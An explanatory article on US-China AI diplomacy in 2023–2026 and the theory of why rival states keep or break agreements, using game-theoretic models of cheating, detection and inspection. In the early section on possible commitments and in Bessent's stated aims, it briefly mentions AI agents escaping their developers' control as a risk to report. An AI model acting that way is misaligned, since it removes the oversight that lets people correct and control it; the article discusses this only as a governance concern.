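# AI safety agreements between rival states: which commitments can be reached and kept

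## What have rival states agreed on AI so far?

An AI safety agreement between rival states is a joint commitment to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), made by governments that compete for markets or military advantage. The most important pair is the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. By early December 2026 the two had no treaty on AI. Both had signed a multilateral declaration in 2023, and in September 2026 their presidents agreed to hold a dialogue and to open a line for reporting AI incidents. After the presidents met again in November, the United States also reported an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Most of what the two countries agreed is recorded only in each government's own summaries.

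The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train them on AI chips, processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to make it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds security holes for a software company can also find them for an army's hackers.

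In diplomacy, a provision is one specific commitment within an agreement, such as a duty to report incidents. Verification is how a state checks that the other side is keeping a provision, using methods such as satellite photographs and on-site inspections. A regime is the set of rules, procedures and shared expectations that govern states' conduct on one issue, and it is broader than any single agreement.

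Rival states could make five kinds of commitment on AI. They could warn each other of dangerous incidents, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control. They could share safety tests and research. They could make access to chips or markets depend on following safety rules. They could also limit military uses of AI, or limit the training of the largest models, probably by capping training compute or requiring developers to report it.

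US-China diplomacy in 2026 has touched on only some of these. The presidents agreed on incident warnings in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected an exchange of good practice in testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent's account is also the source for the military understanding. Trade is involved only indirectly, because the AI talks take place inside the trade talks. Neither government has announced anything on limits to training.

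### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

After a meeting, two governments can publish a joint text recording the result, or each can issue its own summary, which diplomats call a readout. Separate readouts may contain different promises, which matters if one side later accuses the other of breaking one.

| Date | Meeting | Form of the AI result | Same words from both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, Britain | Declaration by 28 countries and the European Union | Yes |
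| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Separate readouts | No |
| 14 May 2024 | Government talks, Geneva | Separate summaries | No |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Separate readouts | Nearly, on one point |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Officials' remarks to the press | No |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | US fact sheet and Chinese eight-point release | Close, except for the name of the technology |
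| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Chinese readout; US remarks on television and at a press conference | No |

Of the agreements listed here, the Bletchley declaration is the only AI text that both the United States and China signed. It sets out shared concerns but creates no duties that anyone could check. Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and agreed to open government talks on AI. Fudan University in Shanghai dates the official dialogue from that meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House readout mentioned addressing the risks of advanced AI systems, while the Chinese readout was vaguer and listed AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and ended with each side issuing its own summary. The two sides came closer in Lima that November, when both readouts included almost the same line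 about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The May 2026 summit in Beijing left little written record of what was agreed on AI. President Donald Trump's visit ended without a joint statement, according to AsiaNews' *Trump and Xi in Beijing* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a long account of the summit, given on 15 May, as *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). It covers Taiwan, tariffs, Iran and student exchanges but does not mention AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), also omits AI, though it is detailed enough to give the number of beef plants that regained access to the Chinese market. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman, answering a question at a press briefing, finally said that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between the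 two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed what Bessent had already said, as The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) noted. The documents are consistent with AI having been a minor item at the summit, or with the two sides not yet having settled what they could say about it.

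In September 2026, the United States and China came the closest they have come to a common text on AI since Trump returned to office. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same three items, with the next round "in November".

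The two governments used different names for the technology. The American text calls it "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term, and claims that both countries agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence". Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", Mint reported, which does not amount to adopting it. The difference probably doesn't matter for these provisions, but a later agreement that imposed real duties would need one definition of the technology it covers.

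After the Shenzhen meeting, held on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the two governments again gave separate accounts. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese version. In it, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, a proposal that does not mention armed forces. A day later, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work.

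The lack of a common text on AI is more significant because the same visit produced one on nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on reducing those risks. The declaration mostly promised more talks, but the three governments did agree on its wording.

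### Did the November round take place?

The September texts called the November exchange the "next" one because a first had already taken place, days before the Washington summit. Whether the next one took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that this meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If that meeting counts, the two sides met their deadline in a conversation of about an hour that also had to cover trade and Taiwan.

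English-language news coverage up to early December appears to contain no report of a separate session or of any later official meeting on AI, though one could have been announced only in Chinese. The scope and operation of the incident channel remained unclear at the time of the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

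By the end of November, the trade promises from the 2026 summits had officials, dates and an agenda, while the AI dialogue had nothing comparable in public view. The Board of Trade, which the presidents created in May to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its farm working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reported. George Chen, a consultant, told The Straits Times in Shenzhen that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results in farm trade might build trust. The presidents can next take up AI at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami in mid-December.

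### Why the Treasury speaks for the AI talks

The US Treasury runs the trade talks with China and also represents the AI dialogue in public. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of the dialogue in May, before Beijing confirmed it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. He set out the dialogue's aims in New York on 10 November and described the military understanding ten days later.

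The arrangement looks the same from Beijing. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. ("First" must mean the first under this mechanism, since Geneva came two years earlier.)

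The same American and Chinese negotiators discuss AI, tariffs and soybeans, on the same schedule. The trade channel had already held seven rounds of talks when AI was added to the agenda, so the two governments did not have to create a new forum. But the officials responsible for AI safety now also have to handle trade disputes. One arose three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing warned of countermeasures.

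In a separate process, the Chinese and US militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Oddly, the finance minister, rather than the military, announces what the presidents decided about AI in war.

### What the two governments want from the dialogue

Both governments say that humans should keep control of AI and that the two leading powers should discuss its risks, but they disagree about where the discussion should lead.

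China wants its AI dialogue with the United States to lead to global rules. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI's development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that a month earlier his ministry had described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for AI worldwide and asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology. Outside the talks, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

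The United States does not want the talks to lead to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent's narrower aims for the talks are to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He also thinks a continued American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States wants to manage risk jointly while keeping its technological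 advantage. That seems a fair summary of what Bessent has said.

Trump's own statements are harder to reconcile. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen he told the other leaders that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of SI and anything else that might control it or hold it back. He granted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News). Then on 20 November, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him and found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

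Kratsios's position offers one way to reconcile these remarks, since a deal between two presidents is not global governance. But it doesn't account for the other half of what Trump said at APEC, where he also rejected anything that would hold the technology back. It is hard to see how a guardrail could avoid doing that. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two statements is American policy until one of the governments publishes a text.

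## Why are trade agreements easier to keep than arms agreements?

The US-China trade promises of 2026 have advanced further than the AI dialogue. Political scientists described a similar gap during the Cold War. Rival states often deal with each other under settled rules on economic issues but seldom on security issues, a pattern called the economic-security divide.

The standard explanation comes from Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984). No world government enforces states' promises, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Anarchy alone can't explain why arms agreements are harder to keep than trade agreements, because states cooperate extensively on economic matters under the same condition. Lipson argued that in security, a state that cooperates and gets nothing in return risks an immediate and grave loss, and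 it usually can't monitor its rival well enough to rule that out.

A government whose trading partner secretly subsidises steel exports will eventually notice its steelworks losing some orders and impose a tariff, whereas one whose rival secretly builds missiles may find out only when they are ready to use. American opponents of SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, said that nobody could check Soviet compliance properly. Lipson attributed the difficulty to the weapons, the treaty's wording and the limits of monitoring without on-site inspection.

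Lipson presented the divide between economic and security agreements as a tendency, with room for exceptions on both sides. He took from Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) the idea that a state that wants to cooperate is in the best position when being cheated would do it little harm but a collapse of cooperation would do it a lot. Lipson thought such positions were more common in economics than in security.

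### The prisoner's dilemma

Lipson's argument is easier to test with numbers, usually by using a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

Two states with an agreement can be in the same position. Each can keep the agreement or break it ("defect"). The table lists state A's benefit first and state B's second, in arbitrary units. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same payoffs in his experiments with the game.

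| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T, the temptation, is what a state gets when it cheats and the other cooperates (5). R, the reward, is what each state gets when both cooperate (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat (1). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets when it cooperates and the other cheats (0).

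If the two states, A and B, meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If B complies, A gets a payoff of 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied.

Repetition can change this, because a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 3 in every period forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30, today.

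Governments differ in how far ahead they look. Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, expected leaders in their final term to care less about the future than leaders who expect re-election. By that reasoning, Trump, in his last term, should put less weight on future cooperation than Xi, who faces no term limit. But a president who cares about his legacy might do the opposite, so term limits are weak evidence of how much either man values future cooperation.

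### How much trust does a first move take?

A state seldom knows what kind of rival it faces. Suppose there are only two kinds. A reciprocator keeps the agreement until the other side cheats, then cheats for good. A habitual cheat breaks the agreement at once and never stops. The state can open by cooperating, and stop if the rival cheats, or it can cheat from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total payoffs are:

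| | Rival reciprocates | Rival always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Open by cooperating | 3 every period = 30 | 0 once, then 1 every period = 9 |
| Cheat from the start | 5 once, then 1 every period = 14 | 1 every period = 10 |

If the state opens with cooperation, it gains 16 (30 minus 14) when its rival is a reciprocator and loses 1 (10 minus 9) when its rival is a cheat. If p is the probability that the rival is a reciprocator, opening with cooperation is worthwhile when 16p is at least 1 − p, so p must be at least 1/17, or about 6 percent. Cooperating first can therefore be the better choice even when the state believes its rival is almost certainly a cheat.

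If only S, the payoff for being cheated, changes from 0 to −50, a state that trusts a cheat loses 51 instead of 1, and p must be at least 51/67, or about 76 percent. The rival's temptation to cheat and the value of successful cooperation stay the same, but a state that would have trusted even a probable cheat now needs to be fairly confident that its rival is honest.

More patience barely helps, because the discount factor would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.998 to bring the required probability back down to 6 percent. That is close to caring about the distant future as much as the present. The figure of −50 is invented, and no government could calculate the real one. But the comparison supports the first half of Lipson's argument, that a severe enough loss can prevent an agreement that both sides would have kept.

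Jervis saw an advantage in splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking more. If the first exchange carries one-fiftieth of the stakes, a cheat can inflict a loss of only about 1 before being discovered, and the required probability falls to about 5 percent. This assumes that a cheat acts at the first opportunity. A cleverer rival would behave well while the stakes were small and wait for an exchange worth cheating on, so a good record on small promises is only limited evidence that a rival will keep large ones.

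### How long can cheating stay hidden?

The calculation so far assumes that each side discovers cheating after one period. Lipson's second point was that discovery may take much longer in security matters. The detection lag is the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side.

If cheating stays hidden for n periods, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the other side stops cooperating, and 1 per period after that. Comparing this with the 3 per period from honest cooperation gives a simple condition. With δ for the discount factor, a reciprocator's threat to stop cooperating deters cheating only if

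δⁿ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

| Periods before discovery (n) | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If each period is a month, a state that expects to hide its cheating for a year will cheat unless it values next month at least 94 percent as much as this month. A state that values next month 90 percent as much (a discount factor of 0.9) will keep its word if discovery takes six months but break it if discovery takes seven.

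S does not appear in this condition. What a victim suffers has no effect on how tempting it is to cheat, at least for a state that cares only about its own payoff. So a severe loss makes states afraid to start cooperating, while a long lag gives them a reason to cheat once they have started. A long lag also multiplies the loss, because the victim keeps cooperating until it finds out. Putting the two together, again with a discount factor of 0.9, gives the lowest probability of an honest rival at which cooperation is worth trying:

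| | Discovery after 1 period | Discovery after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Being cheated pays 0 | 6% | 36% |
| Being cheated pays −50 | 76% | 97% |

Lipson's typical trade agreement is at the top left, and his typical arms agreement is at the bottom right. Governments are rarely 97 percent sure of anything about a rival.

Better monitoring moves an agreement to the left in this table. Jervis argued that inspection could make current cooperation more feasible because it relieves immediate worries and warns of later dangers, even though no inspector can guarantee what a rival will want in ten years. In security matters, inspection also carries a risk, since inspectors looking for cheating may see secrets too.

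### Breakout

Both calculations assume that the victim can withdraw the benefits of cooperation once it discovers the cheating. That assumption can fail in a breakout, a violation that gives the cheater a lasting advantage before the other side can respond. For example, a state could secretly build enough weapons to win a war and reveal them only when its rival can no longer catch up.

Let B be the cheat's payoff in each period after the other side discovers the violation. In the ordinary game, B is 1 because the other side retaliates, and the threat of retaliation deters cheating if the cheat's discount factor is at least 0.50. If part of the advantage survives retaliation and B is 2, the discount factor must be at least 0.67. If B is 3, the cheat gets 5 in the first period and then as much as it would have got by cooperating, so the threat fails at any discount factor.

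Above that point, patience increases the gain from cheating. With B at 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, breakout is worth 41 and honesty 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, breakout is worth 401 and honesty 300. A far-sighted government, usually the best partner in a repeated game, has the most to gain from cheating here because it puts the highest value on a permanent lead.

Oye argued that repetition helps states cooperate only if one round leaves the next round's payoffs roughly unchanged. When attackers have the advantage, a surprise attack changes the options and payoffs of later rounds, so states considering one are in something close to a single-round game, however long they expect to remain neighbours. An agreement exposed to breakout must prevent it, or at least make it detectable in time to respond.

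### Why are security regimes rare?

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players are tempted to cheat. The security dilemma is in one way more discouraging, because it can trap states that have no wish to attack anyone. It arises because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasted this with a householder barring his windows, which alarms only criminals.

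Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, Britain objected that this navy could only be an offensive weapon aimed at the British. Jervis thought the British were right about the German navy but often overlooked the threat from their own.

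The dilemma is more severe for more vulnerable states. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a fairly relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because it had time to see what an aggressor intended. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by the time it was sure, so it claimed the right to interfere in its neighbours' politics before it was sure. In the game, Austria stood to lose far more than Britain from misplaced trust.

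The security dilemma depends on weapons as well as geography. Jervis argued that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. If both conditions hold, a state can arm itself for defence without alarming other states. When neither holds, it has a reason to strike first and no easy way to show that it won't. Lipson observed that fear of a pre-emptive strike had made strategic cooperation harder just when the superpowers most needed it.

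Rivals might still hope to build a security regime that goes beyond single agreements. *Security regimes* (Jervis, 1982) gives three reasons why this is harder than in economics: security is often inherently competitive, mistakes can do serious harm, and a state can't easily tell how much security it has or needs. The last reason has no close parallel in trade, where a government can at least count its exports.

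Jervis did find one security regime that worked, the Concert of Europe. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers passed up advantages they might have taken because they expected the others to do the same. One case is weak support for any theory, and the political scientist Dan Lindley notes that scholars still debate fundamental questions about the Concert. The powers had also just been through two decades of ruinous war, which may have done more to restrain them than any rule could. Jervis did not count relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as a regime, because their rules had little force apart from the two states' power and interests. Yet the two had signed several arms agreements by the time he wrote, so rivals can evidently make particular promises, and sometimes keep them, without a regime.

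### Reciprocity and institutions

Axelrod's work is the more hopeful side of the theory. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. A simple strategy called tit-for-tat won both of his tournaments. It cooperated first and then copied the other player's last move, so it punished cheating at once and went back to cooperating as soon as the other player did. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod argued that self-interested players with no central authority over them could reach stable cooperation this way if they were likely enough to meet again.

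The programs always had a correct record of the other player's last move, an advantage that governments lack. Oye listed other problems that governments face. The two sides may define cheating differently, as the superpowers did over the terms of détente, and as Americans and Europeans did over whether help to a domestic industry amounted to an export subsidy. A government may miss a violation. It may also be unable to respond in kind, because arms suppliers resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has cancelled its own, and industries that compete with imports likewise resist lower trade barriers.

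Because the US and China summarised their AI promises separately, they could disagree over definitions, each honestly believing that it has kept its word and the other has not. Tit-for-tat would then do harm, because the punished side would see the punishment as the first offence.

International institutions can remove some of the obstacles to cooperation. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes cooperation, in which governments change what they would otherwise have done, often after bargaining, from harmony, in which each state's selfish policy already suits the others and no agreement is needed. The book argues that institutions make cooperation easier by giving governments rules for judging each other's conduct and information about that conduct. Institutions also tie each bargain to later ones, so a state known for breaking one rule has trouble getting the next deal.

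Keohane also argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. The postwar economic regimes formed under American leadership, when the United States was far stronger than its partners, and he thought they could outlast that dominance. Trade negotiators therefore inherit many existing rules and institutions, while officials who want rules for a new technology have to create them first. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) pointed out that the prospect of lasting rules can even delay agreement, since it gives states more reason to fight over the terms.

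### Coordination problems

Some agreements solve a coordination problem, in which each side wants to do what the other does. Once they have chosen a rule, neither has much reason to cheat. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers need a common language, and a country that stopped using it would endanger its own aircraft.

Arthur Stein distinguished two kinds of cooperation in *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982). States in a prisoner's dilemma need collaboration. Both sides want an outcome that each is tempted to undermine, so they need to monitor each other and secure compliance. States that mainly want to avoid the same bad result, such as a collision, need coordination. Once they settle on a convention, it is self-enforcing and they don't need inspectors.

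States facing a coordination problem may still disagree strongly about which rule to choose. Each may want the others to adopt its own technical standard, for example. But reaching an agreement mostly ends that dispute, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the danger of cheating begins after the states sign.

Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas can each occur in either economic or security matters. Rival navies that want to keep their ships from colliding have a coordination problem, while governments that promise to stop subsidising their aircraft makers have a prisoner's dilemma. A security agreement may therefore be fairly easy to keep if it concerns an accident that both sides fear, although a state that benefits from frightening its rival may not want the risk to disappear.

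### What if the other side gains more?

Everything so far assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco, a realist (realists hold that states put power and survival first), rejected that assumption in 1988. He argued that states also worry about relative gains, meaning how much they gain from an agreement compared with their rivals, because a partner that gains more could later become an enemy and use its advantage against them. Keohane had already written that governments may resist even mutually beneficial cooperation if it helps others more.

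Grieco expressed the idea as U = V − k(W − V), where U is what the deal is worth to the state, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If a deal would give one state 3 and its rival 5, and each gets 1 without it, the first state accepts when k is 0. When k is 1, the deal is worth 3 − (5 − 3) = 1 to that state, the same as no deal. At any higher k, it refuses, even though the deal would triple its own gain. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, and higher in security than in economics, which gives a second explanation of why trade agreements are easier to keep than arms agreements.

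Concern for relative gains also weakens agreements that share the benefits equally. With k at 1 in the original game, cheating a cooperator is worth 10, because the cheat values its lead over the other side as well as its own gain, and being cheated is worth −5. The lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.50 to 0.78, even when each side discovers cheating after one period.

In one of two replies published in 1991, Duncan Snidal argued that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Two states that care only about their relative position can't make any deal, because one's gain is always the other's loss. But when there are many states, one that refuses a slightly unequal deal falls behind all the others that accept theirs. This argument works well for world trade but much less well for frontier AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

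Robert Powell asked why a state should mind gaining less than its partner. In his model, states care only about their own well-being, but a partner that gains more can use its advantage in a later war. When states would lose little enough by fighting that war is a real option, cooperation breaks down much as Grieco predicted. When they would lose a great deal, the partner can't use the gap this way, and states can accept unequal gains. Powell's version is more helpful than a fixed k because negotiators can investigate whether the rival could use its extra gain to win an advantage by force.

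### Does the divide hold?

Economic agreements fail often enough that their failures need explaining. Lipson himself gave two examples. In 1930 the United States passed the Smoot-Hawley tariff, which raised duties sharply and helped provoke retaliation abroad. On 15 August 1971 it stopped exchanging dollars for gold, breaking a promise on which the postwar monetary system depended.

The second case fits the theory surprisingly well. Under the old system, other governments held dollars as reserves, and a devaluation could cut the value of those reserves at once, leaving no later round in which to recover the loss. Oye therefore grouped devaluation under such a system with surprise attack, because both are close to a game played only once. He also found that some security decisions resemble ordinary trade policy. For example, one year's military budget changes the military balance only slightly,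 and the other side can respond the next year.

| | Close to a single game | Close to a repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Surprise attack when attackers have the advantage | Raising or cutting a military budget |
| Economics | Devaluing a currency that others hold as reserves | Buying and selling currency when exchange rates float |

Trade agreements aren't always easier to monitor than arms agreements, either. Export subsidies can be as hard to see as some weapons, and Lipson thought a major achievement of the 1970s trade negotiations was making non-tariff barriers more visible to foreign producers. Some arms agreements have also lasted. The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences stayed in force for thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

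The divide between trade and arms agreements may also look wider than it is, because much of the evidence for cooperation under trade rules comes from the United States, Western Europe and Japan, which were allies, while the evidence on arms control comes mostly from enemies. Comparing the two confuses the effect of an agreement's subject with the effect of the parties' relationship. Trade between rivals would be a fairer test, and the recent US-China record of tariffs and chip controls is much weaker than the record among allies.

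Oye passed on another warning, from the political scientist Harrison Wagner, that when two states fail to cooperate, the first thing to check is whether they both wanted to. If each superpower preferred an arms race to arms control, no inspection system would have produced a treaty, and we can't infer anything about cheating from the lack of one. Game theorists call this Deadlock. It could also apply to AI limits, if either government would rather race than accept a limit that both sides kept.

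All of this is consistent with Lipson's explanation, which depends on how much a state loses when a rival cheats and how well it can watch for cheating. High losses and poor monitoring are more common in security but can occur in either field, and they predict whether an agreement will be kept better than whether it concerns trade or security. They also suggest that trade agreements are easier to repair as well as easier to keep. The dispute over chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting did not stop the summit or the farm trade talks that followed it.

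## Is AI an economic or a security matter?

The US government treats AI as both an economic and a security matter. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent covered AI testing, the incident channel and planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, The Straits Times reported. In a television interview ten days later, he discussed AI in military decisions and which chips China may buy, the newspaper later reported.

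If Lipson was right, we learn little by classifying AI as a whole, because the harm from being cheated and the ease of monitoring vary from one provision to the next. Two governments risk little by agreeing on a common format for testing models, but if they agree to stop training models above a certain size, each has to worry that the other will carry on in secret.

### Why inspectors can see too much

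Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms when doing so would usually produce the same balance of power for less money than an arms race. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side conduct inspections.

Inspections that reveal cheating may also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For example, someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

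In their model, state A worries that state B will secretly build a weapon. B can stay closed, which leaves A with only its own spies and satellites, or open itself to inspectors. In each period B can pay for an attempt to build the weapon. A successful attempt becomes obvious, and A may also detect one that hasn't succeeded yet. Without inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + q(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

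λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and q is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two states by avoiding an arms race or a war, and A can pass that saving to B as a reward for restraint. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. The cost of the attempt is k, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

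With invented values (δ = 0.9, S = 3, G = 6 and k = 0.5), A has to watch much more closely when B can build the weapon faster:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period (λ) | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating (q) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 50% | 63% |

A more powerful weapon also raises the required chance of detection. If G rises from 6 to 7 while λ stays at 30 percent, the required chance rises from 16 to 31 percent.

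Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement. If A's own intelligence can't meet it, B has to admit inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the better A would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. B won't accept monitoring beyond that point, and this limit is the security requirement. If A needs a 63 percent chance of detecting an attempt but B is safe only up to 40 percent, no inspection scheme will satisfy both, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

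In the model, if inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon. A would detect cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by signing. By this reasoning, the danger of a breakout calls for closer monitoring but doesn't rule out an agreement. But the model assumes that B can make only modest progress in a single period, so it doesn't fit a rival that could gain a decisive lead between two inspections.

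By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing international inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors with enough access to prove that Iraq had no weapons would also have learned how to get past his guards, and captured recordings show that he and his officials discussed this danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

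Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases they chose, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused, though their documents show that governments worried about it.

### How dual-use technologies differ

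The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces this to two properties. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert one form into the other. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a warship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

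The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory might learn the weak points of many other military drones and some trade secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons since the industrial revolution. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

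| Military and civilian forms | Integration | Cases | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Agreements on both: long-range rockets from 1970 and early space technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Many agreements, on warships and aircraft for example, with limited inspections or none |
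| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems |

The last row, called the dead zone, contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States need intrusive inspections to detect cheating with these technologies, but those inspections would expose too much about everything else that uses them.

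A technology can move away from the dead zone or into it. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. Washington wanted to inspect both, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching much larger rockets into space from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

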